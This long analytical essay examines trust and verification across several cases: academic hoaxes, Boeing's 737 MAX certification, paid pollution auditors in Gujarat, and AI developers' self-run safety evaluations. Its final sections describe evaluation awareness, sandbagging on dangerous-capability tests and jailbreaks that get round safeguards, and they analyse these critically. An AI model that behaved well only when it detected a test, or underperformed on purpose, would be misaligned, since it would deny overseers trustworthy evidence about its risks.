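In 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian sent hoax articles to journals in fields such as gender studies, hoping to show that the journals would publish nonsense that suited their politics. They had to stop when a journal and some reporters tried to confirm the identity of one supposed author. By then journals had accepted seven of the 20 papers and rejected six. The hoaxers had sent some papers to more than one journal, making 48 submissions in all, so roughly one submission in seven succeeded.

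The other deception took place on Twitter, where the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced in July 2020 that an anonymous anthropology professor, known as @sciencing_bi, had died of Covid-19. The professor had described herself as a Hopi woman and said that her university, Arizona State, made her teach in person during the pandemic. McLaughlin soon admitted that she had invented the professor. Michael Eisen, a geneticist who had been deceived, said that he and others should have known.

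There had been possible signs of fraud. The professor illustrated her posts with stock photographs, asked for donations through McLaughlin's payment account and sometimes answered questions that people had put to McLaughlin. But a real professor who feared for her job might have done all of this to hide her identity, especially since McLaughlin claimed to be in a relationship with her. Levy thinks the signs were arguably about equally likely whether the story was true or false. If so, they were not evidence of fraud, for the same reason that a copied endorsement is worthless.

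Levy also argues that people who tried to be slightly more suspicious would become much more suspicious. Everyday evidence about whether someone is honest is ambiguous, and a person looking for deceit can read nervousness as a sign of lying and confidence as overcompensation. She would then reject many honest people to catch a few frauds. Suppose that one account in 1,000 is fake, and that a suspicious reader rejects 90 per cent of the fakes and 5 per cent of the genuine accounts. Out of 100,000 accounts, she would reject 90 fakes and 4,995 genuine ones, or about 55 genuine accounts for every fake. Levy expects the burden to fall hardest on members of disadvantaged groups. Listeners already tend to believe them too little, and some impostors, including McLaughlin, have pretended to belong to these groups.

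Levy's defence of the people who believed in the professor is convincing on the signs he discusses, but less so about McLaughlin herself. She had already faced accusations of bullying in an organisation she founded, and Eisen apologised for not supporting the women who expressed doubts about her. Those accusations were a reason to take her word less readily, though they did not show that the professor was imaginary.

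The prediction that a little suspicion will grow into a lot is also more conjecture than finding. Levy supports it with people's well-known tendency to notice evidence that confirms their suspicions, not with a study of people who tried to trust slightly less. Tax inspectors and customs officers seem able to check people all day without coming to think that everyone is dishonest.

Levy limits his advice to networks that work well, where other people and institutions keep deception rare. Reviewers can reasonably take an author's honesty for granted partly because someone else may check. The hoax ended early because a journal and reporters did check. Levy's argument is therefore compatible with asking every author for proof of identity and raw data, which would catch some frauds without requiring reviewers to suspect anyone.

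### People who suffer from distrust

Refusing to trust honest people harms them. In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz quotes the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who wrote in 1990 that he had sometimes looked over his shoulder to see what had frightened a white passer-by, then realised that he was the cause. Thomas observed that white strangers rarely trusted black men in America, even those who dressed and behaved like well-off white men.

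Someone in this position has few good ways to respond. A shopper can zip up his bag and keep his hands in view, but this may look like a thief's trick. If he confronts a shop assistant who is following him, the assistant can deny it. If he puts up with it, he may lose some self-respect. Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. A person who finds that nothing he does earns trust has less reason to try, and he never gets the chance to show that he would have been reliable.

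This is a reason to avoid trusting too little, but it doesn't justify trusting on status. People who give extra trust to high-status parties may give too little to everyone else, and Thomas's experience suggests that a respectable appearance does not protect people against prejudice. D'Cruz offers a way to avoid part of the harm, which is to wait and see before either trusting or distrusting someone. For example, he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues as financial planners, because he has no evidence either way. A patient can likewise trust a famous surgeon and keep an open mind about an unknown one.

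Large institutions suffer much less from distrust than Thomas did. When staff follow a shopper round a store, they insult him, and he can do little about it. Having to submit its boilers for testing delays a manufacturer and costs it money, but it is hardly an insult if the rule applies to every manufacturer.

### Trust that makes the trustee better

If distrust can make people worse, trust may improve them. H. J. N. Horsburgh developed this idea from Gandhi in 1960, and used the term "therapeutic trust" for relying on someone in order to make her more trustworthy. Parents might leave a teenage daughter in charge of the house for a weekend, hoping the responsibility will do her good.

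D'Cruz mentions two ways this could work. One, which he associates with Philip Pettit's *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), depends on the desire for esteem. The daughter wants her parents to think well of her, so she has a reason to live up to their trust. The other, which he associates with Victoria McGeer, depends on hope. Other people's confidence in the daughter encourages her to become the person they hope she is. McGeer thinks it is irresponsible to treat trust purely as a response to evidence, and she sees wanting to calculate the odds like a bookmaker as a sign of immaturity.

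Levy denies that this is real trust if the parents expect their daughter to hold a party. They have relied on her, but they would feel disappointed rather than betrayed if she held one. Even if it isn't real trust, its effect on her matters for surplus trust because it changes t, the actual chance that the trustee performs. Suppose the daughter would behave with probability 0.60 if her parents watched her closely and 0.75 if they trusted her. If they know this and put the chance at 0.75, they have not gone beyond the evidence, because their evidence includes how she responds to trust. If they put it at 0.90, they have a surplus of 0.15, even though trusting her improved her behaviour.

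Trust has this effect only if several conditions hold. The trustee must know that someone is trusting her, and she must care what that person thinks or want to be worthy of the trust. She must already be able to do the task, since being trusted will not give her a skill she lacks. Pamela Hieronymi adds that the trustee may be inspired to prove the trustor's doubts wrong if she thinks they are reasonable, but will find the experiment of trusting her high-handed if she thinks they are not. For the esteem mechanism, she must also expect to lose the trustor's good opinion if she fails, so the trustor must be able to find out.

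The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Karen Jones as saying that only things with wills can be trusted, but that these include firms and government bodies. That doesn't mean a firm responds to trust as a daughter does. If an inspector tells a boiler manufacturer's director that he trusts the company, the engineer who decides whether to repeat a failed test may never hear of it. She may want to do good work anyway, but her manager wants the boiler shipped by Friday. In a small family firm, the inspector might be talking to the person who does the work, so therapeutic trust has a better chance of working.

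A firm may behave well to protect its reputation, but only if customers or inspectors would discover bad behaviour and react to it. Status trust weakens this incentive, because a firm can do poor work for a long time before it loses its status.

The parents risk their own furniture, but a regulator who trusts a manufacturer in the hope of improving it risks other people's safety. D'Cruz raises this worry about Gandhi's advice to trust even suspected enemies, asking what right anyone has to be brave on behalf of more vulnerable people. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, likewise note that warranted distrust can protect others as well as the person who feels it. The philosophers who defend therapeutic trust mostly have individuals in mind, and a regulator would need strong evidence that trust improves firms before relying on that effect.

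### Distrusting experts because of their status

Desmond argues that for some people high status can even be a reason for distrust. He calls this status distrust and thinks it may help explain why some people keep rejecting what scientists tell them, whatever evidence the scientists offer.

His main example comes from precision medicine, which uses genetic and other personal data to fit treatment to the patient. Researchers have too little data from black and indigenous Americans, partly because many of them refuse to share it. Members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, gave blood samples to Arizona State University for research on diabetes. Without asking again, researchers used the samples to study schizophrenia and passed data to other institutions studying historical migrations. The Havasupai sued the university.

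Many tribe members regard themselves as custodians of what their ancestors left them, including their DNA. To them the reuse was a matter of spiritual harm and tradition, while American courts treated it as a question of who owned the data. The researchers could have replied that more research would benefit everybody, including the Havasupai, and Desmond grants, for the sake of argument, that they meant well. But the Havasupai could not be sure that well-meaning scientists would give any weight to a harm they did not recognise.

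Desmond turns this into a general argument about a person of low status who is deciding whether to trust an expert of high status. In outline:

1. If their interests later conflict, other people will tend to support the expert.
2. She has reason to believe that the prevailing idea of how experts should serve the community leaves out some of her core interests.
3. So she has reason to expect that experts who live up to that idea will sometimes act against those interests.
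4. She also has reason to expect that nobody will take her side when they do.
5. So she has reason to distrust the expert because of the expert's high status.

Low status alone does not make the distrust reasonable, because the argument also needs the second premise. Desmond's clearest example is a totalitarian regime that serves itself, controls what citizens can find out and answers to nobody. Its citizens would be right to distrust any of its members because of their rank. He also suggests that the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors deliberately left black men with syphilis untreated, gave black Americans a reason to believe the second premise about medicine. He leaves open how far the argument applies in a democracy governed by law.

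The Havasupai's distrust was less purely status distrust than he suggests. By the time they sued, they knew that researchers at this university had used the samples without permission, which would have been good reason to distrust even a low-status borrower. Status matters more to how they should respond if another university asks for blanket consent, which would let it reuse their data without asking again. They have no evidence against that university in particular, but they have reason to think that its researchers share the first group's values, and that a court would too.

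That is a reason to refuse blanket consent, but not to disbelieve everything scientists say. A Havasupai patient could withhold her DNA from a university and still accept its findings about insulin. Desmond's conclusion is too broad because it does not specify a task. This matters most in his other main example, mothers in rural Romania who refused a cervical cancer vaccine for their daughters, some suspecting a plot to reduce the population. He reads the suspicion as expressing powerlessness more than as a factual claim. That may be the kindest reading, but the vaccine's safety does not depend on how much influence the mothers have, and their daughters bear the risk if the mothers are wrong.

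Desmond offers a "how-possibly" argument, which describes one way in which stubborn distrust of scientists could be rational. He does not claim that most people come to distrust scientists this way, or show that this is the best explanation of any actual case. Misinformation or a sense of injustice might explain the same refusals. His argument does show that the same mark of status can warrant different levels of trust from different people. Suppose a doctor with a medical degree has a 0.95 chance of being competent. If he is competent, he has a 0.90 chance of giving proper weight to the values of patients like himself, but only a 0.60 chance for patients from a community he knows little about. Patients like him should put the chance that he will serve them well at about 0.86, and patients from the other community should put it at 0.57.

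### When status is a good guide

Airline passengers usually know nothing about the pilot except that she is one, but it is reasonable for them to trust her. She could hardly have got the job without showing that she can fly. Serious failures by pilots are hard to hide, and people outside the airline investigate them. She also wants to land safely as much as every passenger does.

A famous fund manager has similar status, but his clients have much less reason to rely on it. A few lucky years can make a reputation, and clients have trouble telling luck from skill. He may collect his fee even if they lose money. A cautious widow and a young banker need different advice, and his fame is no evidence that he knows what each one needs. His clients would do well to start with a small sum and find out more before handing over their savings.

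For cases between these, Worsnip suggests a compromise of treating people with expert status as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. This is sensible when someone is looking for such reasons and would be free to publish them. When the expert controls the evidence, as Enron did, a layperson may hear nothing bad only because nobody else could examine it.

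## Self-certification and paid auditors in other industries

A regulator can usually find out more than a layperson, because it can demand documents and run its own tests. But it often leaves much of this work to the companies it regulates. Under self-certification, a company judges for itself whether it has met a safety standard. In a third-party audit, an outside firm judges this, but the audited company usually chooses and pays that firm. American regulators relied partly on self-certification when they approved Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months. The Indian state of Gujarat relied on paid auditors to measure factory pollution, and four economists ran an experiment there to test what would happen if factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

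### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of new airliners in the United States and confirms that each finished aeroplane is safe to fly. It delegates part of this work to manufacturers under its Organization Designation Authorization programme. When the programme started at Boeing, AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* reported that Boeing employees would oversee tests and certify new designs and technologies on the FAA's behalf. A new FAA office would review Boeing's internal reports and audit its inspection programmes.

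These employees, called authorised representatives, work for Boeing but are supposed to represent the FAA when they judge whether a design meets the agency's rules. The FAA (2026) describes their unit as an independent group within the company. FAA officials who accept a representative's finding because of her role have status trust in her. Like a mechanic's certificate, her role is better evidence of competence than of honesty.

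### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aeroplane's angle to the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

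Democratic staff of a congressional committee spent 18 months investigating how this design won approval. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several occasions when authorised representatives knew something important and apparently did not tell the FAA:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew that Boeing had this evidence.
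- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not deal with the concerns properly, and the representative did not pass them on.

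In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

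The FAA certified the aeroplane in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, false readings from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The same fault had occurred on the same Lion Air aeroplane the day before it crashed, but an extra pilot in the cockpit recognised it and told the crew to cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely. Pilots could evidently survive the fault if somebody knew what to do, which makes the missing page in the manual more serious.

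The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar but less accusatory conclusion. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reports that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The FAA was also at fault. The House committee staff found that the agency had asked too few questions and that its offices had communicated poorly. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for another aeroplane, the 787.

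In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the company's representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. This may help explain why having four people who knew about the simulator result gave so little protection. If each had decided independently, with an even chance of telling the FAA, all four would have stayed silent only one time in 16. But they had the same employer and worked under the same rules, so whatever kept one quiet was likely to keep the others quiet too.

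### How much surplus trust explains

Commercial pressure lowered t, the actual chance that Boeing and its representatives would report a serious hazard. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 work hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. Boeing then withheld information, which kept e, the chance supported by the FAA's evidence, higher than t. When FAA officials agreed to remove MCAS from the manual, they were probably relying on Boeing's earlier description of it. They trusted Boeing more than it deserved, but much of the excess arose because they lacked evidence.

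It is harder to say whether the FAA also trusted Boeing more than its evidence supported. The best evidence that it did is that FAA managers overruled their own experts. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff from February 2020, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, though they answered after the crashes and hindsight may have influenced their answers. But the House committee staff blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A captured official might accept Boeing's assurances while privately doubting them, which would not be surplus trust.

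Staffing also limited the FAA's oversight. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported the inspector general's finding that the FAA continued to struggle with limited engineering resources. An agency with too few engineers has to leave some things unchecked, however suspicious it is, and the FAA again depended on Boeing to know where to look. Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, which would have drawn more FAA scrutiny, and the FAA did not correct this. Boeing therefore influenced how closely the FAA would check its work.

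The law also had gaps. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result with the FAA, and in some cases its representatives broke no rule by staying silent. The FAA treated the MAX as a new version of an aeroplane it had first certified in 1967, and the inspector general found that the agency's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models. More sceptical officials under the same rules might have asked about MCAS, but Boeing could have answered without volunteering the worst result.

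None of the inquiries measured trust, so nobody can say how much of the failure it caused. Surplus trust fits the officials who acted on an outdated description better than it fits the managers who overruled their experts.

### The argument for delegating

The crashes do not show that the FAA should certify everything itself. In September 2025, the FAA said that letting Boeing issue some certificates would free FAA inspectors to do more surveillance during production. This makes sense, because the certificate comes at the end, and a badly fitted part is easier to find before other parts cover it.

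Delegation also uses knowledge that the regulator lacks. Boeing's representatives asked the right questions about MCAS in 2015 and 2016, years before the crashes. A government engineer who had spent less time with the design might never have thought of them. But what the representatives knew did not reach the FAA or change the aeroplane. Ending delegation could have made matters worse by leaving the FAA with fewer people who understood the design well enough to worry about it.

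The work the FAA did itself was not reliably better, either. Its officials let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual, and its managers overruled its experts. Airline safety had improved greatly over the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating a good deal of work to manufacturers. That is hard to reconcile with the view that delegation always fails, though it does not prove that delegation made flying safer.

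### Reform and the return of Boeing's authority

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees risk penalties. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react to a critical new feature before it delegates the feature's review. These rules address the simulator result and the undue pressure quite directly, but they do less about the FAA's shortage of engineers or its managers' readiness to side with Boeing.

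After the law passed, it was still unclear whether the FAA could carry it out. In a February statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chair, Peter DeFazio, promised to push the FAA to implement the law without delay. The DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's existing oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

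The FAA had meanwhile stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aeroplane is safe to operate. It withdrew this power for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. That September, it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. It also fined Boeing about $3.1 million that month, American Machinist reported, for safety violations in the months around the mid-air failure of a door plug on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the power to issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aeroplanes. Airways points out that this does not mean that Boeing is approving the designs again, so the decision has little bearing on how the FAA would handle another system like MCAS.

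The FAA's reason was that, over eight months, it had seen comparable production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. This is a much better basis for trust than Boeing's name. If Boeing's staff had been ignoring faults, the FAA might have seen fewer reported problems in Boeing's weeks.

The comparison is limited evidence, though, because Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks, and James's model of monitored workers implies that a record made under observation can overstate how someone will behave afterwards. The results may also have been similar mainly because the same factory was producing similar aeroplanes. A harder test is whether Boeing's staff would refuse to certify an aeroplane that the company badly wanted to deliver. Boeing is still under pressure to deliver, since Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing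 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that improving quality and regaining regulators' trust is crucial to its plans to increase deliveries. The FAA says it will continue inspecting and auditing production.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor may depend on the company it audits for future business. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hired and paid. The auditors visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

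The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

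Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They began with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to need audits, and randomly chose half in each region for a new audit system. After removing plants that turned out not to need audits, they had 473 left, 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one.

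The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

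Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what independent staff found at the same plants. The shares in this table are derived from the researchers' estimates for all air and water pollutants combined.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Gap |
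|---|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| **New system** | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors had tended to report pollution just below the limit, which attracts less attention than reporting almost none. For soot and other fine particles, they put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, whereas the re-checks put only 19 per cent there. Under the new system, auditors still put 39 per cent of plants in that range, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

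The regulator did not take the old reports at face value, though anyone who did would have had considerable surplus trust in the auditors. It thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them, and the plants and auditors also agreed that the system was unreliable. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what makes auditors trustworthy than about why people trust them. It also shows that justified distrust has a drawback, since an honest auditor's report was no more useful to the regulator than a false one.

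### Cleaner plants and the parts of the treatment

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. They analysed only plants outside a separate experiment on inspections, to keep its effects out of the results. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

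The share of pollution readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cutting pollution, even when its auditor reported honestly.

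Every plant under the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they think some would fail alone. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked them, they could go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get business, even with some re-checks.

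The bonus for accuracy began a year later than the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. Re-checks may also have helped. At plants under the old system, an auditor reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked another of that auditor's clients.

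Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. Better firms joining the new system cannot explain this difference, and neither can the extra income, since a firm could have spent it on better audits for all its clients.

The researchers estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

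### Independence, incentives and checks

The same firms behaved differently under two systems, so an auditor's trustworthiness depended partly on the arrangement he worked under. This complicates the idea of merit trust. A regulator that had carefully investigated an auditor's skill and character would still have been badly misled if it then let the plants choose and pay him. Certificates and degrees did not prevent this, and members of Boeing's unit felt pressure even though the unit was called independent.

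Duflo and colleagues say that in every audit market they know of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and those that issue bonds often pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues also found signs of this conflict of interest in earlier work on credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2002, American lawmakers considered making companies change auditors regularly. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported the idea, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

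Keeping the same auditor also has benefits, because one who has learned a company's books can find things that a newcomer would miss, just as Boeing's representatives noticed weaknesses in MCAS. Duflo and colleagues suggest that, in complicated fields, a regulator might assign auditors for longer than a year, so that they could learn the business without depending on the client for the next contract.

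Random re-checks are better at catching repeated falsification than a single dangerous decision. If an auditor falsifies 20 readings and someone re-checks each with probability 0.20, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.80²⁰, or about 99 per cent. If a manufacturer makes one dangerous design decision among many sound ones, the same rate of checking gives only a 20 per cent chance of examining it. The checker would then have to recognise the danger, which is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. For rare and serious hazards, a regulator needs some way to learn which decisions worry the company's own engineers.

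The people who check can also be influenced. Duflo and colleagues warn that the college staff might eventually collude with the auditors. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran those tests after the crashes, while it was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

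## What developers' own AI safety evaluations ask others to take on trust

Boeing's representatives had to apply rules the FAA had written, but companies that build advanced AI models usually write the safety standard themselves, test their models against it, judge the results and publish a summary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both do this. They call the tests safety evaluations and report them in documents known as system cards.

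A safety evaluation might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Outsiders can repeat few of these tests. Developers keep many of the questions secret because publishing them could help someone make a weapon, and a later model might learn the answers in training. The public version of a model also has safeguards that block dangerous requests, so testing it does not show what the model could do without them.

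### From a risk to a release decision

The developer first chooses which dangers to look for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. An outsider can check this choice more easily than any later step, because she needs only the list to notice that a danger is missing.

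The developer then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it will treat a model as dangerous. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. Both come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company can revise. Anthropic used to describe CB-2, the higher threshold, as the point where a model significantly helps threat actors, but changed this to the point where it functionally substitutes for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and that attackers face many obstacles besides a lack of expertise.

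The wording of a threshold can affect whether a model is judged to have reached it. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Under the old wording, that statement might have meant that it had. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns which obstacles matter, and anyone can read the new wording, but Anthropic did not need an outsider's agreement to adopt it. The choice of threshold also depends on how much danger is acceptable. A reader can therefore believe Anthropic's results but reject its threshold, as Bennett's patient could believe a diagnosis but reject the treatment.

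Next, developers have to turn the threshold into a test. They can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes such as virology questions, and they decide which substitutes are good enough. Outsiders can read the scores but usually not the questions. The scores also become less useful as models improve, because a test that every new model passes cannot show which of them is more dangerous. thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of a July release, that Anthropic's tests of autonomy had reached this point and that the company was relying on general impressions instead.

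A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may have it too. The failing model may need better instructions, more time or different software tools, or its safety training may make it refuse. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task 60 per cent of the time with the best tools, but only 20 per cent with the tools the testers tried. If the threshold is 50 per cent, they will wrongly report that the model is below it.

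Outsiders need much the same access as the developer to check elicitation. For a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, received a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw written reasoning, and the public has access to neither.

The developer then interprets the results, often by comparing the new model with one it has already judged. This saves work, but small differences add up. If six models in a row are each 5 per cent more capable than the one before, the last is 34 per cent more capable than the model they started from. The FAA made this kind of comparison when it treated the 737 MAX as a new version of an old aeroplane. An outsider can check the latest comparison from published scores, but also needs to know why the developer judged the first model as it did. Someone who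 disagrees with the developer's method may still agree with its decision. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier model, thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release it but that its evaluation process was breaking down.

A developer can release a dangerous model with safeguards, and the developer itself decides whether they are good enough. One common safeguard is a classifier, a program that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic also reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Claude Opus 5.5 to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). People try to get round safeguards with specially worded requests called jailbreaks. Outsiders can test the safeguards quite well, because anyone with an account can attack the released model. But they can start only after the release, and someone who finds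 a jailbreak may keep it secret or sell it.

Finally, the developer decides what to publish. In March 2026 METR saw an unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a synopsis of what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, which gives readers some reason to trust the parts they cannot see. However, METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Readers can't tell whether METR would have written such a post differently without that condition.

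A published system card can also change. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that OpenAI edited two sentences in the GPT-5.5 card in September, replacing links to two blog posts with a link to a newer one. The edit was harmless, but few readers would have noticed a more serious one. A long card can also be hard to check, and the one for Claude Opus 4.8 is 244 pages. Participants in Shockley and Fairdosi's experiment trusted agencies more after reading a proposal in complex language.

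### When a model recognises a test

Anyone who relies on a safety evaluation assumes that the model will behave in use as it does in tests, but it may not. Tests often have telltale features, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat, and a model's output can depend on them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It doesn't require the model to have a mind or a plan, because training may have led it to respond differently to situations that look like tests.

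This can distort results in two ways. A model that would misbehave in real use may behave well in a test of its conduct. A model may also "sandbag", or perform below its ability, in a test of dangerous skills. Either way, the model looks safer than it is, and repeating the test will not help if every version has the same telltale features.

Bayes' rule shows how much reassurance can be lost. Suppose that, before any testing, the evidence supports a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. Suppose also that a safe model passes a set of tests 95 per cent of the time, and that a misaligned model passes 10 per cent of the time if it cannot tell tests from real use. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is then

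0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) = about 0.006

or 0.6 per cent. Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the tests 80 per cent of the time and always passes when it does. Its overall chance of passing is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.82, and the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

0.05 × 0.82 / (0.05 × 0.82 + 0.95 × 0.95) = about 0.043

or 4.3 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that a pass can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on something the score does not reveal.

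Testers can try to make tests more like real use. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and admits that the company's testing still has limits. Developers can also monitor how a model behaves when their own staff use it and compare that with its behaviour in tests. To check whether a model recognised that it was being tested, outsiders need the full test records, preferably with the model's written reasoning. Even these may not settle the question, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

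### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model treats it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The card also says the model is far from substituting for Anthropic's research staff, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low".

| Claim about Opus 5.5 | Who tested | Who judged | Who confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
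| It has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's summary cites nobody outside the company |
| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Anthropic calls the outside findings consistent with its own, but METR did not check any threshold |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR reviewed the argument a month later, using only Anthropic's report |

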